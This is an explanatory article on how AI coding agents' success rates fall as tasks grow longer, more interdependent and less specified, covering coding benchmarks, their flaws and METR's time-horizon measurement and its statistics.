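# How AI success on coding tasks falls as the tasks grow longer and more open-ended

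## The range of coding tasks and how they are scored

Language models are the AI systems behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers measure how well they write computer programs by giving them programming tasks and counting the successes. The success rate depends heavily on the size of the task. The best models almost always get a short function right when the request says exactly what it should do. They fail more often when the work would take a skilled person days, when many parts of a program have to change together, or when nobody has written down what a good result looks like. Software companies care about this pattern because it affects which work they can give to models. It also matters for forecasts, since much of the argument about how soon AI will automate skilled work depends on how quickly models are becoming able to do longer and more open-ended tasks.

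A language model on its own only produces text. A *coding agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools: the model outputs a request to open a file or run a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then generates its next step. The software around the model, which supplies the tools, the instructions and the record of earlier steps, is the *scaffold* (some researchers say "framework" or "harness"). A scaffold can be small. In July 2025 the team behind SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports, released one of about 100 lines of Python, and a model using it solved 65% of the tasks in a screened version of that set. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task. Runs of the same agent at the same task can end differently, so careful studies make several.

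### From a single function to an unsettled project

The smallest standard tasks ask for one function, a named piece of code that takes an input and returns an output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 such problems. One of them, `incr_list`, asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4], which takes one line of code. Answers are scored with *automatic tests*, short pieces of code that feed the function a known input and check the output. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their model, OpenAI's Codex, had trained on code from the code-hosting site GitHub, which already held solutions to many published puzzles. Difficulty varied a lot even among these small tasks. A single try by Codex passed the tests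 for `incr_list` about 90% of the time, but only 17% of the time for a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, and 0.5% for one that unscrambles text after a simple letter rotation.

Fixing a bug means changing existing software, most of which the agent has never needed to understand before. Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a feature called `floatformat` that rounds numbers for display. A user reported on the Django bug tracker that asking for 20 decimal places of 42.12345678901234567890 printed 42.12345678901234400000. The user included a short script that reproduced the error, and explained that Django was converting an exact decimal number into a floating-point number, which keeps only about 16 digits.

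That report is now a task in SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from 12 popular Python projects. They kept 2,294 of about 90,000 proposed code changes, choosing those that developers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with at least one new test. The agent gets the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood before the fix. The projects average about 438,000 lines in 3,000 files, and the agent has to find the few lines relevant to the issue.

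Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, compared two runs on the Django task that used the same scaffold. The agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps. It browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and ran several checks before submitting. The agent built on GPT-4, an older model, took 36 steps. It found the right file but edited it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

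The agent submits a *patch*, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. The scoring software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen. Tests in the first group come from the developers' own fix. They fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Tests in the second group passed before the patch and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken something else. If any test in either group fails, the run fails. Claude 4 Sonnet's patch passed and GPT-4's did not.

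A pass means only that the code passed those tests. The developers' own fix for `floatformat`, the reference answer for this task, introduced a crash on zero values, which Issaris later reported in *floatformat() crashes on "0.0000"*. The tests that came with the fix cannot have covered that case. Human reviewers also look for things that tests leave out, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of the agents' test-passing patches.

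Adding a new feature requires the agent to design code as well as repair it. A user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for its class diagrams to show the types that programmers declare, so that a text field would appear as "a : String". Even this modest feature requires work all the way from the code that reads a class to the code that draws it. In a large company, a feature may also involve more than one programming language. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 changes from the company's own work, nearly all from a 43-million-line codebase written mostly in Java and C++.

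Whole programs are larger tasks than single features. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 20 such projects in *SWE-Marathon* and estimate that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One project is to write a C compiler from scratch in Rust. The compiler is scored on 896 tests that compare its behaviour with that of gcc, a standard C compiler. Another project is to build a working copy of the chat service Slack. For this one, an AI agent also uses the finished product through its screen and judges the interface. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a variant from Meta in which the agent receives a program that it can run but not read, plus the user documentation, and has to rebuild the program.

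In the most open-ended tasks, nobody has settled what the software should do. For example, a manager might ask a developer to make sign-up less confusing for new customers. The developer has to find out what confuses them, choose what to build and decide when it is good enough. No one can write hidden tests beforehand because there is no agreed result to test for. Benchmarks barely cover this kind of work. CodeClash, which the SWE-bench team released in November 2025, gives models a goal instead of a defined task. Senior SWE-Bench, which includes open-ended features, adds a judgement of design taste to the score. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that the best model solved 56.8% of tasks without that judgement, and that the best score with it was 29.1%, from a different model.

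### How the scores have moved

In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one try each, while GPT-3, an earlier general model, solved none. According to *SWE-bench*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Codesota, the leading models scored above 95% on HumanEval by 2023. The test is therefore no longer useful for comparing good models.

Scores on SWE-bench started far lower. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. It was not run as an agent: a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its patch in a single attempt without running anything. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that needed editing, it still resolved only 4.8%. Giving models tools and running them in a loop raised scores considerably. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on an easier subset ranged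 from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. The choice of scaffold has mattered less since then. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the gap between scaffolds running the same model shrank from 19.4 percentage points to 3.8 and then 0.9 over three generations of Claude.

Some of the early failures came from flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and rejected 68.3% for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. It drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set in August 2024, up from 16% on the original. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in half a year.

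OpenAI then investigated whether the models had stopped improving or the benchmark could no longer measure their progress. It audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not consistently solve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them had serious flaws, including the pylint feature. The hidden tests for that feature require a helper function to be named `get_annotation`, as in the developers' own version, but that name isn't in the request, so a working patch can still fail. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score roughly 84%.

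Some scores were also too high. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks, presumably because those tasks were in its training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and the research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

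The replacement, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, was meant to offer longer and more varied work. Top models scored around 23% at first, and eight months later the best had reached 80.3%. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's earlier recommendation of the benchmark after a review judged about 30% of its tasks broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for a single space when the hidden test required two. Such errors make the last few points of any of these scores hard to interpret, but they cannot account for a climb from 2% to 80%, even allowing for the easier mix of tasks in the screened set.

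Agents now fail on longer and more open-ended tasks than before. In *SWE-Marathon*, published in June 2026, no agent finished more than 30% of its runs, though the tests did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. Researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities built another benchmark from real users' requests. On its 273 tasks, GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the individual requirements on average but met all of them in only 26.4% of tasks, according to Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026). These tasks are harder than everyday work because the researchers picked requests where users had struggled with AI tools, repeating themselves or undoing the agent's changes by hand.

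### Working time, dependent parts and specification

These comparisons measure task size in several ways, most often by *working time*, the hours a skilled person would need. Researchers either time people doing the task or ask experts for an estimate. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that fewer than one in ten tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take more than an hour.

A task can also be big because it has more *dependent parts*, pieces that must fit together for any of them to work. The usual measure is the number of files, functions, languages or kinds of change. In Snowflake's set, agents passed 55% of runs on changes that spanned Java and C++, compared with 80% on changes in Java alone. In the Alibaba benchmark, all ten models did worse on tasks with three or four kinds of change than on tasks with one or two.

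A program's size doesn't fully capture how hard a coding task is. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a small trial by the news site VentureBeat, which planted five problems in a program of about 8,400 lines and gave four models three tries at each. Every model fixed the simplest bug every time, but none fixed the case in which two separate errors hid each other, although the program was the same size throughout.

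Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that need at most ten changed lines in one file, and that reviewers thought would take a developer under an hour. None of 19 agents solved any of them. One task is to fix a bug in the plotting library matplotlib that doubles a figure's resolution every time a user on certain screens saves and reloads it. The developers' fix takes three lines in the code that saves the figure. The best agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files in the code that draws to the screen. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the twelve failures to similar misjudgements about where in the program a fix belongs. Some of the failures may instead be due to faulty tasks, since OpenAI audited tasks that models kept failing and found most of them faulty.

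*Specification* is how much of the desired result is written down. It has no standard unit, so researchers ask people to judge it. OpenAI's reviewers marked 38.3% of the original SWE-bench tasks as underspecified. In one of these tasks, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, noticed that a setting named `copy` had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. The developers discussed it and decided to keep the setting for now but warn users that it would be removed. The agent never sees that discussion, but the hidden test checks for the exact wording of the warning.

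Longer projects usually have more dependent parts and leave more unspecified, but not always. The C compiler is long and full of dependent parts, yet it is very well specified, because running gcc settles nearly any question about the right output. The scikit-learn request is tiny but barely specified. So if success falls as working time grows, some of the fall may come from the added parts or the missing specification, and a plot of success against hours alone cannot separate these causes. When OpenAI removed vague tasks from SWE-bench to make it fair, it also removed most of the evidence on how models handle vague requests, which are common in ordinary software work.

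## Measuring the size of a task by human working time

Researchers favour working time as a measure because it applies to almost any task. Comparing 80% on HumanEval with 80% on SWE-bench is not useful, but a one-line function, a bug fix in Django and a C compiler each take a person some amount of time, so all three fit on one scale. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for this reason.

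The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Length is the time a person needs for the task, not the agent's running time. Agents that solve a task are usually much faster than people (METR, 2026), so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time.

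### Timing skilled people

METR's original suite had 170 tasks. One of the shortest is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. One of the longest is to make a program that simulates financial trades run 30 times as fast by writing code for graphics chips, which takes about eight hours. The tasks came from three collections, and METR needed a different way of timing people for each.

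METR timed its own staff on the 66 shortest tasks, using a web app built for the purpose because its usual set-up adds seconds or even tens of seconds to an attempt. Another 97 tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take between a minute and 30 hours. For these, METR hired software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security specialists with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. For the last seven tasks, a set of machine-learning problems called RE-Bench, METR gave each person eight hours to score as high as possible. The average score became the mark that an agent has to reach.

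METR used more than 800 human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. If several people finished a task, its length is the *geometric mean* of their times, which is the square root of the product for two people, the cube root for three, and so on. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. A few people take far longer than the rest, and the geometric mean keeps their times from dominating. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did. According to METR, ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

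The calculation leaves out failed attempts. On the two collections of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR dropped the rest because many people failed for reasons that have little to do with the task. Some lacked the right expertise, and others gave up early, partly because the pay scheme made it worthwhile to leave a hard task for one with a likelier bonus. But dropping failures also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If three people finish a task in four hours and five others are still stuck after eight, the recorded length is four hours, although most people needed more than eight. On the longest tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues have less confidence in those lengths and suspect they are too low.

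The failures also make it awkward to apply the same measure to people. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of about an hour and a half for the people they had timed, although METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because some people quit early. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives more weight to the human success rates and estimates the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. By that standard, models have improved much faster than METR's own figures suggest, but this result depends on the assumption that people who gave up could not have finished.

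### Estimates for the longest tasks

If nobody finished a task, or METR never asked anyone to try, a researcher estimates how long it would take. The researcher may consult an expert, the times for similar tasks, or informal trial runs. The original suite had 21 such estimates. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of the 31 had measured times, compared with 6 of the original 14. Long tasks are expensive to time because each attempt costs at least a day of a specialist's pay and may well fail.

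These estimates have become more important as models have improved. When the best models could manage tasks of a few minutes, errors in the lengths of the longest tasks hardly affected the results. By March 2026, METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, a range where most task lengths are estimates. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take that number literally, partly because long tasks more often have "guesstimated" times (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest update in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). It adds tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

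In March 2026 METR (2026) checked the accuracy of task times by comparing how long different people took to finish the same task, and by comparing estimates with later measurements. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, meaning the typical time for people like those METR hired. About 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. So a task estimated at eight hours could plausibly have a true length of two hours, or of 32.

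With random errors this large, some tasks rank among the longest because someone guessed too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter on average than METR has recorded. A model that solves them then gets too much credit. METR's rough correction lowers the horizons of the best models by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. The error from discarded failures works in the opposite direction, and it is unclear which is larger.

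### Newcomers and people who know the code

All these times are for skilled people who have never seen the software before. Someone who works on a program every day knows where things are, which bugs have come up before and what colleagues will accept. Kwa and colleagues call this knowledge *context* and measured its effect using a few real issues from one of METR's own projects. Contractors from METR's usual pool needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the project's code.

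In one case, a script crashed with a missing file or directory error when saving a chart. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. Another issue was a request to change a statistical calculation. The maintainer took 20 minutes. The contractor took 113, and the code still needed changes before METR could use it. The contractors often had to learn what a tool was first.

The range of 5 to 18 comes from only four comparisons, and in three of them the maintainer needed five minutes. A newcomer has to learn the project only once, so the gap probably narrows on longer work. The gap still matters to a software company interpreting a horizon, because a task that METR would list at eight hours might take the company's own developers an hour or two.

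Kwa and colleagues also checked whether maintainers' or contractors' times better predicted what models could do. They ran three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, on the same issues, and the results fitted the contractors' times better. For example, a request for simple comments in ten Python files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and the models failed at it in all of about 30 runs. The models knew the tools better than the contractors did but had trouble with the larger context of a real project. METR's choice to time newcomers was therefore sensible, because an agent opening a project for the first time also lacks that context. Agents in late 2026 may keep notes and instructions about a project, and the 2024 runs cannot show how far the comparison still holds for them.

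The task times in SWE-bench Verified are estimates rather than measurements. Developers hired by OpenAI to review the tasks sorted them into four bands by how long they thought each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. To compare these estimates with its own times, METR converted each band to a single figure and then had contractors do six of the tasks.

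| Reviewers' time band | Length METR assigned | Average time of METR's contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 33 minutes (four tasks) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | not timed |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours 12 minutes (two tasks) |
| Over 4 hours | 8 hours | not timed |

The guesses were about right for the longer tasks but mostly too low for the shortest. The four tasks guessed to take under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few for a precise correction, but the pattern is consistent with newcomers spending a fixed amount of time getting to know the code, which would lengthen a small fix proportionally more than a big one.

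The error affects comparisons between models. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons for several 2024 models from the SWE-bench bands and from METR's own tasks. Claude 3 Opus, a weaker model that could do mainly easy tasks, had a horizon of less than a minute based on the bands and over six minutes based on METR's tasks. For o1, a stronger model, the two figures were much closer, at 51 and 39 minutes. If the estimated lengths of easy tasks are too short, older models look worse than they were and progress looks faster. The bands are also a poor guide to long tasks, because only three of the 500 tasks are in the top band, so one extra success there raises a model's score for the band by 33 percentage points.

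### Is human time a good proxy for difficulty?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but think the whole scale is arbitrary, because the time a task takes depends on many things besides how hard it is. Counting the words in a passage takes a person longer if the passage is longer, and longer still if it is in an unfamiliar alphabet. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade, and Marcus and Davis ask where songwriting should go on the graph. METR's figure for GPT-4 was then about four minutes. They think one could assemble two reasonable sets of tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and find that GPT-4 got half of each right.

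In a January 2026 post on the limits of the method, METR accepts that a horizon is always relative to a particular set of tasks. When it enlarged its suite that month, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, mostly because of the new tasks and chance variation between runs. The kind of work matters even more. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The post puts the coffee-making horizon of one Claude model at about two minutes.

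So a time horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence about other work. Marcus and Davis also claim that the scale makes no sense even for software, but the evidence is mostly against them. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success across METR's tasks. Some of that correlation comes from the wide range of task lengths, since models would be expected to do better on three-second tasks than on eight-hour ones. Within a narrower range, human time can predict success much less well.

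In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They used item response theory, a method from exam design that infers how hard each question is from who gets it right. Over most of the range, tasks that take people longer were steadily harder for AI, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. So a rise in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

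METR staff watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may partly explain the flat stretch, because that time has almost nothing to do with how hard the task itself is. The best models of 2026 have horizons far above this stretch, where human time tracks difficulty better, though the longest tasks there have the fewest measurements.

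### Who METR timed

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects to how METR chose and paid the people it timed. METR recruited about 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and the original suite has roughly three successful attempts per HCAST task. Witkin considers this sample far too small and too biased to represent software engineers in general. He also points out that METR paid people by the hour, so those who took longer earned more.

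The bonuses weaken the argument about pay because they rewarded success and speed. Someone on $100 an hour, doing a task that took people four hours on average, would get $200 extra for succeeding and another $400 for being the fastest. Taking an extra hour would earn them $100 but put the $400 at risk. The sampling objection is stronger. METR acknowledged in its January post that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people in its pool, and that different conventions for human times could easily change a horizon by a quarter or more.

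METR's main reply is that such errors hardly affect what it set out to measure, the speed of progress. If everyone METR timed were half as fast as a typical professional, every task's listed length and every model's horizon would be twice what they should be. But the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would stay the same, and the doubling time depends only on that ratio. Even an error that grows with task length would have a limited effect, because the task lengths in the suite differ by a factor of about 10,000. However, the post includes a warning from Tom Cunningham, also at METR, that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if the estimates are consistently too high or too low.

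In a comment on the AI news site Transformer, Witkin responds to a related defence, that other benchmarks show a similar trend. Witkin says many of those benchmarks also use annotators' guesses instead of measured times, so they may share the same errors. The SWE-bench bands, for example, are annotators' guesses.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

METR's standard calculation treats each task's length as exactly known, so its confidence intervals reflect the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but not uncertainty in the human times. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique of the trend, also took the human times as given for lack of raw data, and warned that its intervals were therefore too narrow.

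On 29 November 2026, an analyst posting as ErnestScribbler published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis that drops that assumption. It accounts for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts, and the rougher estimates for tasks that nobody finished, and calculates how these affect the horizons and the doubling time.

Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by only 14%, but the intervals were already very wide, often a factor of two in each direction, because the number of tasks was limited. A consistent error has a larger effect. If all the times are off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons move by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which fits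 METR's suspicion that leaving them out made hard tasks look shorter than they are.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is good support for METR's claim that it measured the trend better than the level. ErnestScribbler names one possible bias that the available data could not test. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and that could change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

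### Other yardsticks

The number of lines changed is the simplest alternative to working time, but it can make a task look easier or harder than it is. The matplotlib bug that all 19 agents failed to fix needs three changed lines, while METR's request for comments touched ten files and took a maintainer five minutes. The line count is also unknown until someone has written a solution.

Steps and *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and generates, have a different drawback because they depend on the agent as much as on the task. The two agents that worked on Django's rounding bug took almost the same number of steps, though only one of them fixed it. Token counts vary with the scaffold. One scaffold that Kwa and colleagues used prompts the model for a single command at each step. Another, Triframe, prompts it for a plan and six candidate commands, has it score all six twice, and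 runs the best. The same model could use several times as many tokens with Triframe on the same task, in the same number of steps. These counts are useful for working out what a run costs, but if they measured task size, a task would change size every time someone improved the agent.

OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and models' success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance software jobs that records what each one paid, more than $1 million in total. Price had seemed a more promising measure because a client sets it before any agent has tried the work, and one would expect better-paid jobs to take longer and be harder for AI. METR's January post says its author still doesn't know why price and success didn't correlate.

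Another approach is to let the models' results define difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian did. *BRIDGE* (2026) does this to avoid timing people on every new benchmark. It infers a difficulty score from how models perform, matches the scores to human times on tasks where those exist, and then predicts human times for the rest. This takes much less work, but any errors in the original human times carry over to the predictions. It also can't estimate the difficulty of tasks that every model fails, which matter most for measuring the next models, because the results show only that those tasks are harder than the others.

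METR has itself proposed a measure in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value below that budget, and the person is above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. To estimate the human cost, METR still had to know how long people work to make the training 1% faster. It interviewed two of the most active contributors, consulted an AI model, and settled on roughly 16 hours at $150 an hour, a figure it describes as very uncertain.

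## The time horizon and the success curve behind it

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR runs the model several times on each task, fits a curve of its success rate against the time the tasks take people, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues set out this method in March 2025, and METR was still using it, with more tasks, for the models it measured in spring 2026.

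### From runs to a curve

Kwa and colleagues gave each agent about eight runs at each of their 170 tasks. METR now makes six runs per task. Every run must count as a success or a failure, so on tasks that produce a score, a run succeeds if it reaches the mark set by people.

Many of the tasks come in *families* of similar tasks. One family, for example, has the agent find a formula that fits some data, at several levels of difficulty. A model good at this kind of problem will pass several of them, so a large family could dominate the result. METR therefore weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of a quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. Dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

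METR then assumes that success falls with task length along a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% and declines towards zero:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

In this formula, t is the length of the task, p(t) is the probability that the model succeeds, and METR estimates H and b separately for each model. When t equals H, t/H is 1 and the probability is one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. The steepness of the curve is b. Only the ratio of t to H enters the formula, so going from one minute to two has the same effect on the curve as going from four hours to eight.

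The steepness, b, is easier to interpret through the odds of failure, which are the probability of failing divided by the probability of succeeding. Rearranging the formula gives odds of (t/H)^b. If b is 1, doubling a task's length doubles the odds of failure, while if b is 0.5, the task has to be four times as long for the odds to double.

METR estimates H and b by *maximum likelihood*, which means finding the pair of values that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. Tasks of every length influence both numbers, so METR can estimate a model's horizon even if few tasks are close to that length. However, results on one-minute tasks can also change an estimate of many hours.

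### The 80% horizon and a worked example

Many users would want a success rate higher than 50%, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. It comes from the same curve. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives (t/H)^b = 0.25, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = H × 4^(−1/b)

The steeper the curve, the closer the 80% horizon is to the 50% horizon. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter.

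The formula can also be used in reverse to recover a model's whole curve from its two published horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first is 10.7 times the second, so 4^(1/b) = 10.7, and b = log 4 / log 10.7, or about 0.585. With that steepness, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.5.

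For a one-hour task, t/H is 60/289, or 0.208. Raising this to the power 0.585 gives 0.40, so the predicted success rate is 1/1.40, or about 71%. The table repeats the calculation for other task lengths and for two other models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's pair of horizons for GPT-5. The 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is an approximation calculated from a percentage change in METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices.

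| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | b | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 8 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 | 94% | 66% | 26% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.58 | 91% | 71% | 43% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.59 | 95% | 81% | 56% | 33% |

The 40-hour column is an extrapolation, since METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours when it tested these models. The three rows are only roughly comparable because METR tested the first two models on the original suite and the third on the enlarged one.

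The five-minute column has a different problem, which is that the curve for Opus 4.5 is below the curve for GPT-5 on every task shorter than about 20 minutes, although Opus 4.5 is the stronger model overall. The Decoder concludes from the models' nearly equal 80% horizons that Opus 4.5 is mainly better at longer tasks. That may be right, but the formula could produce the same pattern by itself, because it has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. Thomas Kwa explained in METR's January 2026 post on limitations that a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its successes there flatten the whole curve. He described the 80% figure as something of an afterthought and would prefer a more flexible curve on a benchmark with enough tasks to support one.

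Horizons at higher success rates are even less reliable. The formula for a 99% horizon is H × 99^(−1/b), which gives about seven seconds for Opus 4.5, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If broken tests made 2% of tasks impossible, no model could succeed on more than 98% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

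### The drop in early 2025

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, it reported that the best models almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than about four minutes, and succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks longer than about four hours. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6, released less than a year later, gives a success rate of about two thirds at four hours. In May 2026 METR warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

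The early results also show how loosely the curve can fit. *How to game the METR plot* looks at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first release, which had a horizon of 59 minutes. It succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, which suggests a horizon above an hour, but it failed every task of two to four hours. A logistic curve can't stay at 60% and then drop straight to zero, so the fitted curve ran below the observed success rate between half an hour and two hours and crossed 50% too early. The model was probably unlucky in the few two-to-four-hour tasks it was given, since Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes solved tasks of more than four hours.

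### Confidence intervals

A different set of tasks would have given a different horizon. To estimate how different, METR uses a *bootstrap*, which simulates new sets of tasks by resampling the original one. A computer draws task families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families, and runs within those tasks, in the same way. It fits the curve to this artificial data set and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

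The confidence interval for a time horizon usually extends about a factor of two in each direction, but for Opus 4.5 it ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the model's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end of that interval is more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite.

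The intervals widen because METR needs failures to locate the point where a model stops succeeding. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so only a few long tasks lowered its fitted success rate at the longest task lengths. Some of the resampled data sets are missing several of those tasks, and the curve fitted to them falls so slowly that it doesn't reach 50% until well past 30 hours. The lower end of the interval moves less because the model's successes on the many shorter tasks rule out a very low horizon.

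Running the model more times on the same tasks would hardly help. METR (2026) said in its February progress report that it needs more long tasks. The long tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November should produce more failures by the best models.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. If the suite contains unusually easy four-hour tasks, every model's horizon is too high, and much of that error cancels in a comparison. Even so, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

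### How the choice of curve changes the estimate

The bootstrap assumes the logistic formula is correct. In March 2026 METR's Alexander Barry tested how much the results depend on that formula and on other choices in the analysis. He focused on Opus 4.6, whose horizon was then the longest and the least constrained by data.

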